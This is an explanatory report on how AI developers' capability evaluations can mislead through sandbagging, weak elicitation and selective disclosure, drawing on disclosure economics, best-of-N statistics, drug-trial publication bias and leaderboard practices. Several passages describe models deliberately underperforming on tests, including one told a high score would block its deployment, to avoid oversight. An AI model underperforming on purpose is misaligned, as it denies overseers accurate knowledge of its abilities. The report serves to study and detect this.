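# Sandbagging and selective disclosure in developers' evaluations of their own AI

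## From a trained model to a published capability figure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers, the organizations that build AI models, run many of these tests on their own systems and publish some of the results. Most developers are companies run by people, but the term also covers an organization in which AI systems carry out the evaluations. Customers use the published scores to compare products. Governments, researchers and the public use them to judge how fast AI is improving and whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

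Two practices can make the scores misleading. Sandbagging means that the model, or the developer testing it, deliberately keeps an evaluation score low. Selective disclosure means publishing some true results and withholding others, so that the published set is misleading.

### Why people measure scores as well as spending

Much of the concern about these practices centers on self-improvement, in which a developer uses its own AI to build better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen measures for tracking it. Some cover the developer's inputs, such as staff, money and computing power, and others cover the outputs.

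One of the input measures is the share of research spending that goes to computing:

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, this share should rise, because the developer pays for more computing relative to salaries. But it also rises when a developer starts a larger training run, when chips become more expensive, or when staff waste computing time. Another measure tracks how a developer divides its computing between training, experiments, its own use of its models, and serving customers. Chan and colleagues warn that more efficient methods can reduce the computing needed for the same activity, and that companies may categorize their activities differently. A developer that wanted to appear slower could therefore classify its research agents under product engineering.

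Efficiency gains can make a developer's computing figures misleading even when it reports them honestly. If a developer halves the computing it uses to improve its AI, and in the same year finds methods that need half as much computing for each improvement, its reports will show a decrease even though its models are improving as fast as before.

Test scores avoid this problem, since they register the improvement whatever resources the developer used to achieve it. But a rising score does not show whether better algorithms, better data or more computing caused the rise. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real research, so high scores can indicate that automated research is getting closer, but not how close it is. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures in combination. Some data on inputs is already public. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated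 AI Research* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has reported on productivity and on the resources its research uses, but has not proposed thresholds for these measures at which limits would apply.

The more serious weakness of scores is that the party under measurement usually produces them.

### Five choices between the model and the figure

Anthropic tracks its overall progress with a capability index (AECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The models it covers include Claude Opus 5, a large language model from July 2026. To get from a trained model to a score on such an index, the developer decides which checkpoint to test, which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out the model's best performance, who scores the answers, and what to publish.

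A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, to test whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. Safeguards can affect scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports from their system card that in 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a safety refusal interrupted the work and the older Opus 4.8 took over. As a result, Fable scored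 slightly below Mythos. Both scores are useful for some purposes, but only the Mythos score comes close to measuring what the underlying model can do.

The choice of tests can change how capable a model appears by more than this. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress at the usual rate, on an index of general skills called the AECI, but showed a big jump on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work without giving it a broad set of general skills. If so, the AECI was a poor measure of how much the model could speed up research, which was the question that mattered most.

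Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic ran most of Fable 5's coding tests at the maximum effort setting and averaged the scores over five trials. The model was more accurate on hard coding tasks when it had more thinking time, so a lower setting would have produced a lower figure. Anthropic copied the figures for competing models from their developers' own publications, so a reader who compares the models' scores is also comparing different companies' elicitation.

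Someone then has to score the answers. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran additional tests. An outside evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims. In-house scoring can go wrong without any bad intent. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it described a grading change for one benchmark, BenchCAD, that the company had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself. A reader who had only the score and the description could hardly have noticed it.

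To merge the separate scores, the AECI uses the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The method rests on item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school and aptitude tests. In a standard version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The share of tasks that the model should solve is

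1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores. When the slope a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty solves 50% of the tasks. A model two units above that level solves 88%, rising to 98% at four units and 99.8% at six. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that a large gain in capability hardly changes them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years as the typical time to saturation. An index can outlast its benchmarks because it puts them on a common scale, so hard tests can replace easy ones.

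According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks. So the developer decides which subset to use. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations, where earlier launches had used 25. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistical consultant found that the older models' values had also shifted slightly, and inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them all on the smaller set. Index values from different system cards may therefore not be comparable, though nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the 11 evaluations to make the model look better or to hide anything.

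An index can also measure the speed of progress. The acceleration factor is the index's recent yearly growth divided by its earlier yearly growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score by any developer has grown 90% faster since April 2024, an acceleration factor of 1.9.

Such factors matter because of capability thresholds, the levels of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, sets a threshold at the compression of two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. OpenAI's policy has a threshold for models that help its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, by 2024 standards. Under either policy, someone must judge whether a score means the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September,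 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". To reach that conclusion, Anthropic had to judge how long a speed-up must last to count as sustained and how much of it came from AI. Outside evaluators can judge differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

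In the last step, publication, Anthropic uses two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each model release and describes that model. A risk report covers all the company's models at the time of writing and appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A model that Anthropic keeps for internal use has no release to trigger a system card, and the public learned of Model 2 from the August risk report. In an earlier post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the consultant complains of having to extract the index's numbers from a plot because Anthropic published them in no other form. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, noted that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test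 suites and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. Readers of a published figure also need to know how many results the developer had to choose from, because the best of many scores tends to overstate a model's capability.

### Sandbagging, weak elicitation and selective disclosure

In a 2024 paper, Teun van der Weij and co-authors defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, and applied the term to developers as well as models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, credits them with coining the term and describes an experiment in which they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. This comparison is essential because wrong answers alone could equally have resulted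 from ignorance.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbagging" more narrowly, to mean that a model conceals its true capabilities. On the wider definition, a developer also sandbags if it deliberately gives a model too little time on a weapons test to keep the score under a threshold, even though the model is doing its best.

An honest failure to elicit a capability can produce the same low score as sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that nobody had trained to underperform. The original test had not brought out all of those models' ability, but no one intended the shortfall, so it was not sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) offers evaluators who cannot inspect a model's internals a statistical test for distinguishing sandbagging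 from incompetence based on the model's behavior.

With selective disclosure, the measurement may be sound. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. By Brinsa's account, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched the central estimate, so whether it misled anyone is debatable, but it omitted the company's uncertainty about whether the factor was above or below two.

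### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

Customers and investors reward high scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices below a set of achievements that includes a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours, and solutions to two open problems in black hole physics. Chan and colleagues expect developers to share strong results voluntarily, for marketing and recruiting, but note that developers could omit weak results or report them selectively.

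Developers can also benefit from low scores, because a model that crosses a threshold may need costly safeguards or a later release. Chan and colleagues add that companies could understate how far they have automated their research because they fear government intervention, and that evidence of AI outperforming human researchers could alarm the public about unemployment or a loss of control. Developers may also withhold detailed results that could help rivals catch up. When METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could accelerate other developers.

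A developer can respond to both sets of pressures at once, because they affect different tests. The Opus 5 system card reports record results on several outside benchmarks and also concludes that the model falls short of the threshold for automated research. Both findings may be correct. But a developer that wanted to bias its results could put more effort into eliciting the model's capabilities on the coding benchmarks that customers read, and less on the tests that trigger safeguards. An outsider therefore cannot correct for bias by adjusting every score in the same direction.

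A developer's incentive to understate a model's capabilities also varies by threshold, and it should be strongest where crossing the threshold would require new measures. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, although the company acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes this threshold. The matching safeguards were already in place for earlier models, so the cautious classification added little burden.

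A model may have its own reasons to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) says the usual reason is to avoid additional oversight or intervention. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a test in which researchers gave a model a goal in mathematics research and told it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Its performance dropped, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Because the researchers built that conflict into the instructions, the result shows that a model can act on such a motive but is much weaker evidence of how often one arises in ordinary testing. A model may also underperform without any motive. Taylor and colleagues note that a clumsy attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may leave the ability intact and merely train the model not to display it. A developer could then publish a figure that is too low without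 knowing it. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 in internal use found no sandbagging, which is reassuring to the extent that the monitoring could have recognized it.

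## What can be inferred from results the developer chose to publish

A published capability score is often one of several the developer could have published. Readers who know how many there were, and whether the developer wanted to look strong or weak, can correct for much of the selection.

### The best and worst of several scores

Suppose a developer trains ten equally capable variants of a model, tests each once and publishes only the highest score. Each score reflects both true ability and luck, such as which tasks happened to be on the test. If the luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of the ten scores exceeds the true mean by about 1.54σ on average. With 27 variants, the excess is about 2.00σ. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates both figures, using numerical integration. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, a developer that publishes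 only the lowest score understates its models' ability by the same amount on average.

If each variant has a 60% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the standard deviation of its score, σ, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The developer can then expect to publish about 65% by choosing the best of ten variants, or about 55% by choosing the worst, without altering any answers. The same selection effect occurs when a developer tries out private variants on a public leaderboard and reveals only one. The first few variants have the largest effect, since choosing between two shifts the expected score by 0.56σ, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than one σ.

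A popular approximation for the excess is σ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of scores and ln is the natural logarithm. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, presents it more carefully as an upper bound. The proof, which *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) sets out, starts from any positive number λ. The exponential of λ times the largest score cannot exceed the sum of the same exponentials over all N scores, and for scores centered on zero that sum averages N·e^(λ²σ²/2). It follows that the expected excess is at most

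(ln N)/λ + λσ²/2

This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives the formula.

The bound is loose when N is small. It gives 2.15σ for ten scores and 2.57σ for 27, so using it to correct a best-of-ten score would subtract about 0.6σ too much. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, found that it was still too high for a million scores, giving 5.26σ when the true value is 4.86σ. They recommended that statisticians stop using it as an approximation unless N is enormous. They proposed instead the level that a single score has a 0.56/N probability of exceeding, which is 1.59σ for ten scores and 2.04σ for 27.

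All these figures assume that the scores vary independently. Variants of one model that take the same test tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their scores differ less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves, and if all the scores are identical, it disappears. The variants may also differ in real ability, in which case the top score partly reflects a better model. When ability and luck contribute equally to the variance in scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The developer can estimate how much of the lead is real by testing the winner again on fresh tasks, because the luck of the first test does not carry over. The second score is unbiased as long as the developer publishes it regardless of the result.

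Developers can also avoid best-of-N bias, the inflation that comes from reporting the highest of several scores, by using a fixed rule to choose which snapshot of a model to report. Anthropic's practice of reporting the final snapshot of Claude Opus 5 avoids this bias, provided that test scores did not decide which snapshot became the final one.

Selection need not do much harm if readers know how many results the developer chose from. In a 2021 paper on strategic sample selection, the economists Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random ones. Which are more informative depends on the shape of the noise, and with normal noise it is the selected results. The best of ten scores then has a standard deviation of only about 0.59σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single random score. A reader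 who knows that a score is the best of ten can subtract 1.54σ, its average upward bias, and get a better estimate than a single random score would give. A reader who knows only that there were between one and 27 scores cannot tell how much to subtract, and the right amount could be anything from nothing to 2σ.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, skeptical readers can make a developer publish everything, even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with boxes of apples. If the seller promises on the label that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, they should assume that it is empty.

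Suppose readers know that a developer has tested its model and that the score is 20, 50 or 80, each equally likely. The developer wants to look strong. If it publishes nothing and readers assume an average result, they credit it with 50. A developer with 80 does better by publishing. Readers then realize that a silent developer must have 20 or 50, and their estimate falls to 35. Now a developer with 50 does better by publishing too. Only a developer with 20 has any reason to stay silent, so readers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

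In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the result for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but may not misreport it. Likewise, a developer withholds a test score only if readers will then assume it scored at least that high. If readers are right on average, the score they assume is the average among the developers that withheld theirs. If one of those developers scored below that average, another must have scored above it, and that one would have published. So in equilibrium every withheld score equals the readers' estimate, and withholding it conceals nothing.

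The argument rests on several assumptions. Readers must know that the result exists and that the developer has seen it. The developer must be unable to lie, and it must be able to publish, and readers to check what it publishes, without expense or effort. Readers must also know which direction the developer prefers, draw the skeptical conclusion from silence, and adjust their response when their estimate changes even slightly. Milgrom acknowledged that the first assumption is strong, since the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

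Publishing often has a cost, such as the help it gives competitors. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains Jovanovic and Verrecchia's standard model of this case. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and publication costs a fixed amount c, the developer hides every score below 2c. A cost of 0.1 hides the lowest fifth of results. But a cost does not always prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure fails only if publishing would leave some developers worse off than revealing the worst possible result at no cost. If the cost were always half the score, even a developer with a low score would gain something by publishing, and full disclosure could survive.

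A pass-or-fail decision can also remove a developer's reason to publish. Suppose a customer will buy a model if its expected score is at least 0.4. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a customer who sees no result expects 0.5 and buys. A developer whose model scored 0.9 then gains nothing by publishing, so every developer can stay silent, and the customer will also buy a model that scored 0.1. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyzes situations like this, in which the reader has only a few possible actions. Capability thresholds have the same structure, since a model either needs extra safeguards or does not.

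The assumption that readers know whether a developer wants a high or low score is doubtful for AI developers, who may want to show high scores to customers and low ones to regulators. Suppose readers know that a score between 0 and 1 exists but think the developer is equally likely to want to look strong or weak. If the developer is silent, they estimate 0.5. A developer that wants to look strong then hides any score below 0.5, and one that wants to look weak hides any score above it. The estimate is correct on average, so readers have no reason to revise it, neither developer gains by publishing a hidden score, and half of all results stay hidden even though readers know they exist. Readers can draw firmer conclusions from silence about a single test whose purpose makes the developer's preference clear.

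### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors do not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager with none cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

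For test scores, suppose that a result exists with probability p and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer wants to look strong and publishes any score above some level t. Readers who see nothing are in one of two situations. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and their best guess about the model is 0.5. With probability pt the developer is hiding a score between 0 and t, which averages t/2. Their estimate after silence is therefore

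[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a result exists and t is the score below which the developer hides it. The developer hides scores below about 0.41 if p is 0.5, and below about 0.24 if p is 0.9.

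| Probability that a result exists | Scores hidden | Chance that readers see nothing | Chance that silence conceals a result | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 |

The true average is 0.5 in every row, so a reader who averaged the published scores would overestimate the AI models, most of all where tests are rare. Readers who reason as the model assumes are right on average, but they still make mistakes about individual developers. At p = 0.5, they estimate 0.41 for both a developer hiding a score of 0.1 and an honest developer that never ran the test, although the fair estimate for the honest developer would be 0.5.

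A developer that wants its model to look weak does the reverse, publishing low scores and hiding any above 1 − t, which is about 0.59 when p is 0.5 and 0.76 when p is 0.9. Readers who see no result from a test of dangerous capabilities should therefore raise their estimate of how capable the model is, and raise it further the more likely it is that the developer ran the test.

A developer can therefore hide less when readers know which tests it ran. For each test on a reliable list, readers know that a result exists (p equals 1), so they can assume that a missing result is bad. The list also has to be complete. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of such models is that unraveling fails when readers do not know how much evidence there is and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. A fund manager can omit early losses by pretending to have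 a shorter trading record. Similarly, a developer that ran twelve benchmarks and did badly on four can present the other eight as the full set.

When readers know how many results there are in total, even partial publication can be informative. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can do this only because he knows N, and Milgrom left open what happens when he doesn't.

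However, a developer that had to list every test publicly might avoid running any that could embarrass it. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies senders who must pay to gather evidence, and finds that openness about the gathering lets them commit to learning less. The main model assumes that senders cannot hide evidence they have gathered, and the paper acknowledges that the conclusion might reverse if they could. A public list is safer when combined with a required minimum set of tests, because the developer cannot then avoid a bad result by skipping those tests.

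### What happened with antidepressant trials

Researchers have measured how much selective publication can distort the evidence from drug trials. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the trials they intend to use in their application. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze. Researchers can therefore compare the published studies with a nearly complete record.

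*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's judgments with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, 37 appeared in journals. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 remained unpublished, 11 appeared as if they were positive, and three appeared as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

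The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured a drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA data. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished ones accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference. The remaining 0.04 came from how the journals reported the trials they did include. In the 11 recast trials, the outcome the researchers chose in advance showed no significant effect. Two of the articles gave that outcome less prominence than a more favorable result, and nine omitted it.

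Readers of the journals had few clues that results were missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no pattern of small trials reporting larger benefits, a common warning sign, in the published data for these drugs. It also found that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, so the journals misrepresented both how well the drugs worked and how they compared. Comparisons between AI developers could be misleading in the same way if some publish a larger share of their results than others.

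These figures do not prove that drug companies deliberately concealed bad results, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the sponsors had failed to submit the studies or the journals had rejected them. Readers were misled either way. The problem also extends beyond psychiatry. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of it in 40 medical conditions.

### What trial registration fixed

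The FDA's register already existed, but it did not reliably give doctors the missing results. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the FDA's files on six antidepressants under freedom-of-information law. The files they received lacked the average improvement for nine adequate trials in which the drug had failed to beat the placebo.

The US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials whose sponsors had registered them beforehand. A 2007 law required sponsors to register many trials and to post results.

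In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% of the older negative trials. The inflation of the average effect was 0.05 for the newer drugs, compared with 0.10 for the older ones. It fell to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those were the doses that had performed well.

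The list of trials in that paper suggests that registration helped get results published. Of the 30 trials, 22 are listed with a public registry number, and the results of all 22 reached a journal in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number remained unpublished, and all six were negative. With so few trials this is only suggestive, and the trials may have differed in other ways, such as their age. Turner and colleagues also note that lawsuits and public criticism put pressure on drug companies in the same period, so some of the improvement might have happened without the new rules.

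Registration did not stop researchers from presenting negative results as positive. Two of the registered negative trials appeared only in a combined article, which based its positive conclusion on a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The article reported the separate negative results on the fifth page of its results section. Another analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, covered 105 older and newer trials and found five negative ones whose summaries concluded that the treatment worked. Compliance was also weak. By 2022 the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in accrued fines under the 2007 law, and many journals still published trials that had registered late or not at all.

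Turner and colleagues favor Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers have any results. A developer could similarly announce a test in advance and promise to publish the outcome. The record of antidepressant trials suggests that the announcement would have to specify the model version, elicitation method and scoring rule as well as the test, since the developer could otherwise change any of them after seeing the score.

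It would be harder to confirm that a register of AI evaluations was complete than a register of drug trials. A drug trial lasts for months and involves patients, doctors and hospitals, any of whom can reveal that it took place. A developer can run a capability evaluation on its own computers in an afternoon, and outsiders may have no way to know about it unless checkpoints and test runs are logged in a register that the developer cannot secretly change.

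## Choosing the tests, the effort and the score to report

Choices about testing have changed published scores by between a point or two and most of the scale. Many of these differences have innocent explanations, and direct evidence that a developer meant to mislead is rare.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators assume that each model has a strength π, and that model i beats model j with probability

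π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Leaderboards that rank models by votes give them the scores that best fit those votes, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, which covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests themselves in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing anonymously. They found 27 from Meta, ten from Google and one from the startup Reka. Meta tested all 27 in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The developers saw the private scores and did not have to publish them.

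How much this raised the published scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one part of their paper that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but in another part they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. They also ran a real experiment in which they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

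LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The response adds that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that if the variants differ in real quality, helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose.

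The operators are right about the overlap, but a developer who picks the highest score exploits that noise. If the intervals are the usual 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high on average. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about five, which is plausible if each variant collects more votes. Luck alone therefore probably added 10 or 20 points, far less than 100. That hardly changes a model's chance of winning a contest, but it can move the model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

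A higher score that reflects a real difference between variants is fair only if the public gets the variant that earned it. The public did not get the Llama 4 variant that Meta entered on the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Meta customized the model deliberately, but the operators attributed the episode to how Meta interpreted their policy, not to an attempt to deceive.

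The evidence of intent is weaker for the 27 variants. Meta chose to test them, but developers often finish training with several candidates and need a way to choose between them. Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they could not tell how much higher the winner scored than the rest.

They also complained that only a few favored developers knew about private testing. The operators replied that their policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operators have a commercial interest too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their paid evaluation service for developers and other businesses reached $100 million in annualized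 revenue within eight months.

Private testing also gives developers a supply of the questions that voters ask. Of the questions that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data and compared their answers to 500 Arena-style questions with those of a Llama model. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%. Arena's operators pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the comparisons, so the gain on the real leaderboard might differ. Even so, a developer that trains for one test and advertises the result can show a large improvement that doesn't appear on other tests.

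Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that its developer tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it receives enough new votes. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that the same model will go on general release. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, but only 47 on the official list. The leaderboard now shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold. An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the standing instructions their model received. The current text lacks this provision.

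Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither rule. New votes reduce how much luck inflates the winning variant's score, but about 60% of that inflation remains if Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones instead of starting again.

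### Too little computing, too few attempts

A developer can get a low score without the model deliberately underperforming, by testing it in conditions that fail to bring out what it can do. This is called under-elicitation, and it can also happen by accident. The simplest way to do it is to limit the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts scores 20% if it gets one try, but has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. The second figure is the relevant one for a dangerous task that an attacker can retry.

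The computing budget can matter as much. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may use on each task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute raised this cap step by step while keeping the models the same. It found that going from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

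AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its narrow cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest tasks benefit most from a larger token budget because the computing a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, while an hour-long one uses millions. A cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and the model fails them even if it could have solved them with more tokens.

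Caps can also hide acceleration, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A developer that kept the same cap every year for consistency could honestly report much slower progress than it was making.

AISI had itself used the 2.5-million-token cap in earlier work. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it did so to keep results comparable, and it acknowledged that the cap limited the models' success. A developer may also set a small budget simply to save money. A low cap is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, unless the developer applies it only to tests of dangerous capabilities.

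More computing does not always improve scores. AISI found no benefit beyond the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, perhaps because models gain most where they can check their own work, as they can by running code. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly used up its tokens on Cybench, a set of security challenges, but a much larger budget barely improved its results. Running out of tokens therefore does not prove that a model could have done better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a step cap or time limit can also make scores level off, so a plateau does not prove that a model has reached its limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance rose by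 a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor.

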